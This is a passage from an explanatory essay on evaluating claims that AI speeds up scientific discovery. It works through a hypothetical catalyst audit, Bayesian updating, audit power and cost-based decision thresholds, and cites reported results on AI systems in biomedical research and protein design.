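Reports did quadruple, from 500 a year to 2,000. The laboratories passed 80 of the 200 baseline catalysts and 44 of the 200 newer ones. Scaled to all reports, that makes about 200 working catalysts a year before and 440 after, a ratio of 2.2 with an interval from 1.6 to 3.0. The companies tested 20 new catalysts a year in the baseline period and 33 in the test year, or 1.65 times as many, so both measures pass.

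Given the chances in the table, the audit raises the agency's belief in the claim from 20 to 75 percent. The agency had put the chance of the companies' result at 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so that result raises its belief to 88 percent. The agency announces a provisional confirmation and leaves the $100 million where it is.

Eighteen months later, a university group shows that some of the newer catalysts don't work. Traces of platinum, itself an excellent catalyst, had dissolved from the electrodes of automated test cells and settled on the samples. These cells were rare in the baseline period. The auditing laboratories missed the problem because they had copied the published set-up. On retesting, 32 of the 200 newer catalysts and 76 of the 200 older ones pass, which works out to 320 a year against 190. The ratio falls to 1.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4.

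The agency withdraws the provisional verdict. If it treats the audit simply as a failure, the probability it assigns to a doubling drops to 21 percent, about where it started. That drop is a little too large, because a ratio of 1.7 only narrowly fails and would be more likely than a ratio of 1 if the pace had really doubled.

A report that the claim was false should add that catalyst discovery has probably sped up, since the whole interval lies above 1. It is less clear whether AI is responsible, because the number of chemists in the field also rose by 20 percent. Working catalysts per chemist are therefore up by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from just under 1 to about 2. The agency could narrow that interval by auditing another few hundred catalysts, or compare the field with a similar one where AI tools arrived later.

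### Dismissing a real acceleration

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real gain because most of the new reports are bad. People who have learned to distrust counts are especially prone to this. In the catalyst example, the share of sound reports fell from 38 to 16 percent and most of the new reports were worthless, but chemists were still finding 130 more working catalysts a year than before.

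Small audits will often miss modest gains. If the number of working catalysts had risen by 25 percent while reports quadrupled, an audit of 200 reports from each period would fail to detect the rise about four times in five. An audit that finds "no significant acceleration" should therefore also state the smallest acceleration it could reliably have detected.

A related problem is that some measures take years to reflect a change. Clinical Laboratory International reports that in May 2026 *Nature* published work on two AI systems that help with several steps of biomedical research. One, Robin, searches the literature, analyses laboratory results and proposes the next experiment. If systems like these speed up drug development, the effect may not appear in drug approvals until the late 2030s. Someone who accepts only approvals as evidence would call the claim unconfirmed for ten years, whatever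 happens in laboratories.

Sceptics also sometimes reject a result because of who reported it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Claude designing binders, proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, for 15 targets. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 percent. Anthropic ran the project and wrote the report, which is a reason for caution. But two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design. Most of the targets come from standard benchmarks, so readers can compare the success rates with published ones. Adaptyv Bio, an outside testing company, has published its own account. These results are much better evidence than a count of proposed molecules, although designing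 a binder is only one early step towards a drug.

Critics can also raise the standard after a result has met it. For example, an AI system finds a pattern that specialists hadn't published, and critics object that the enzyme involved was already known. If the system then found a new enzyme, someone would object that it had no use. Each objection may be correct, but a person who always has another one can't learn anything from the evidence. Writing down the threshold in advance holds both critics and the people producing the results to the same standard.

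### Letting the costs set the threshold

How sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. If the cost of acting on a false claim is A and the cost of ignoring a true one is B, acting is the better choice when the probability of the claim is above

A / (A + B)

Suppose moving the agency's budget would lose $60 million worth of good research if the claimed doubling hadn't happened, and leaving it in place would forgo $20 million worth if it had. The agency should move the money only if the probability that the doubling happened is above 75 percent, so it would have moved it at 88 percent. A small pilot programme that would waste $3 million if the claim is false, and could bring the same $20 million benefit if it is true, is worth funding above about 13 percent. At 21 percent, the agency should therefore leave its budget in place but can still fund the pilot.

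With an 88 percent chance of being right, the agency expected to lose about $7 million by acting at once (a 12 percent chance of losing $60 million). Waiting 30 months made sense only if the delay would cost less than that. When a delay would be expensive and the decision is easy to undo, it is reasonable to act on a provisional verdict and keep checking.

For some decisions the threshold should be very low. If AI does speed up biology, dangerous techniques may arrive sooner along with cures, and an agency that guards against engineered diseases would act far too late if it waited for approved drugs to confirm the speedup. If being unprepared would do nine times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, the agency should start preparing once the probability of a speedup reaches 10 percent. A health ministry, by contrast, should be nearly certain before it cancels a planned hospital on the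 expectation that AI will soon cure most of its patients.

People also disagree about these thresholds because a wrong decision affects them differently. A company that sells research software gains from early acceptance and loses little if the claim fails three years later. Professional sceptics gain from exposing bad claims and rarely suffer when they delay a good tool, so neither they nor the company should set the threshold for a funder or a patient.

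The word "confirmed" would tell readers very little if everyone used it at their own threshold. Evaluators should publish the probability that a claim is true, the measures behind that estimate and the date. They should call the claim "confirmed" only if the probability reaches a high threshold stated in advance, such as 95 percent after the correction period. A ministry or a company can then act at a lower probability without claiming that the matter is settled.
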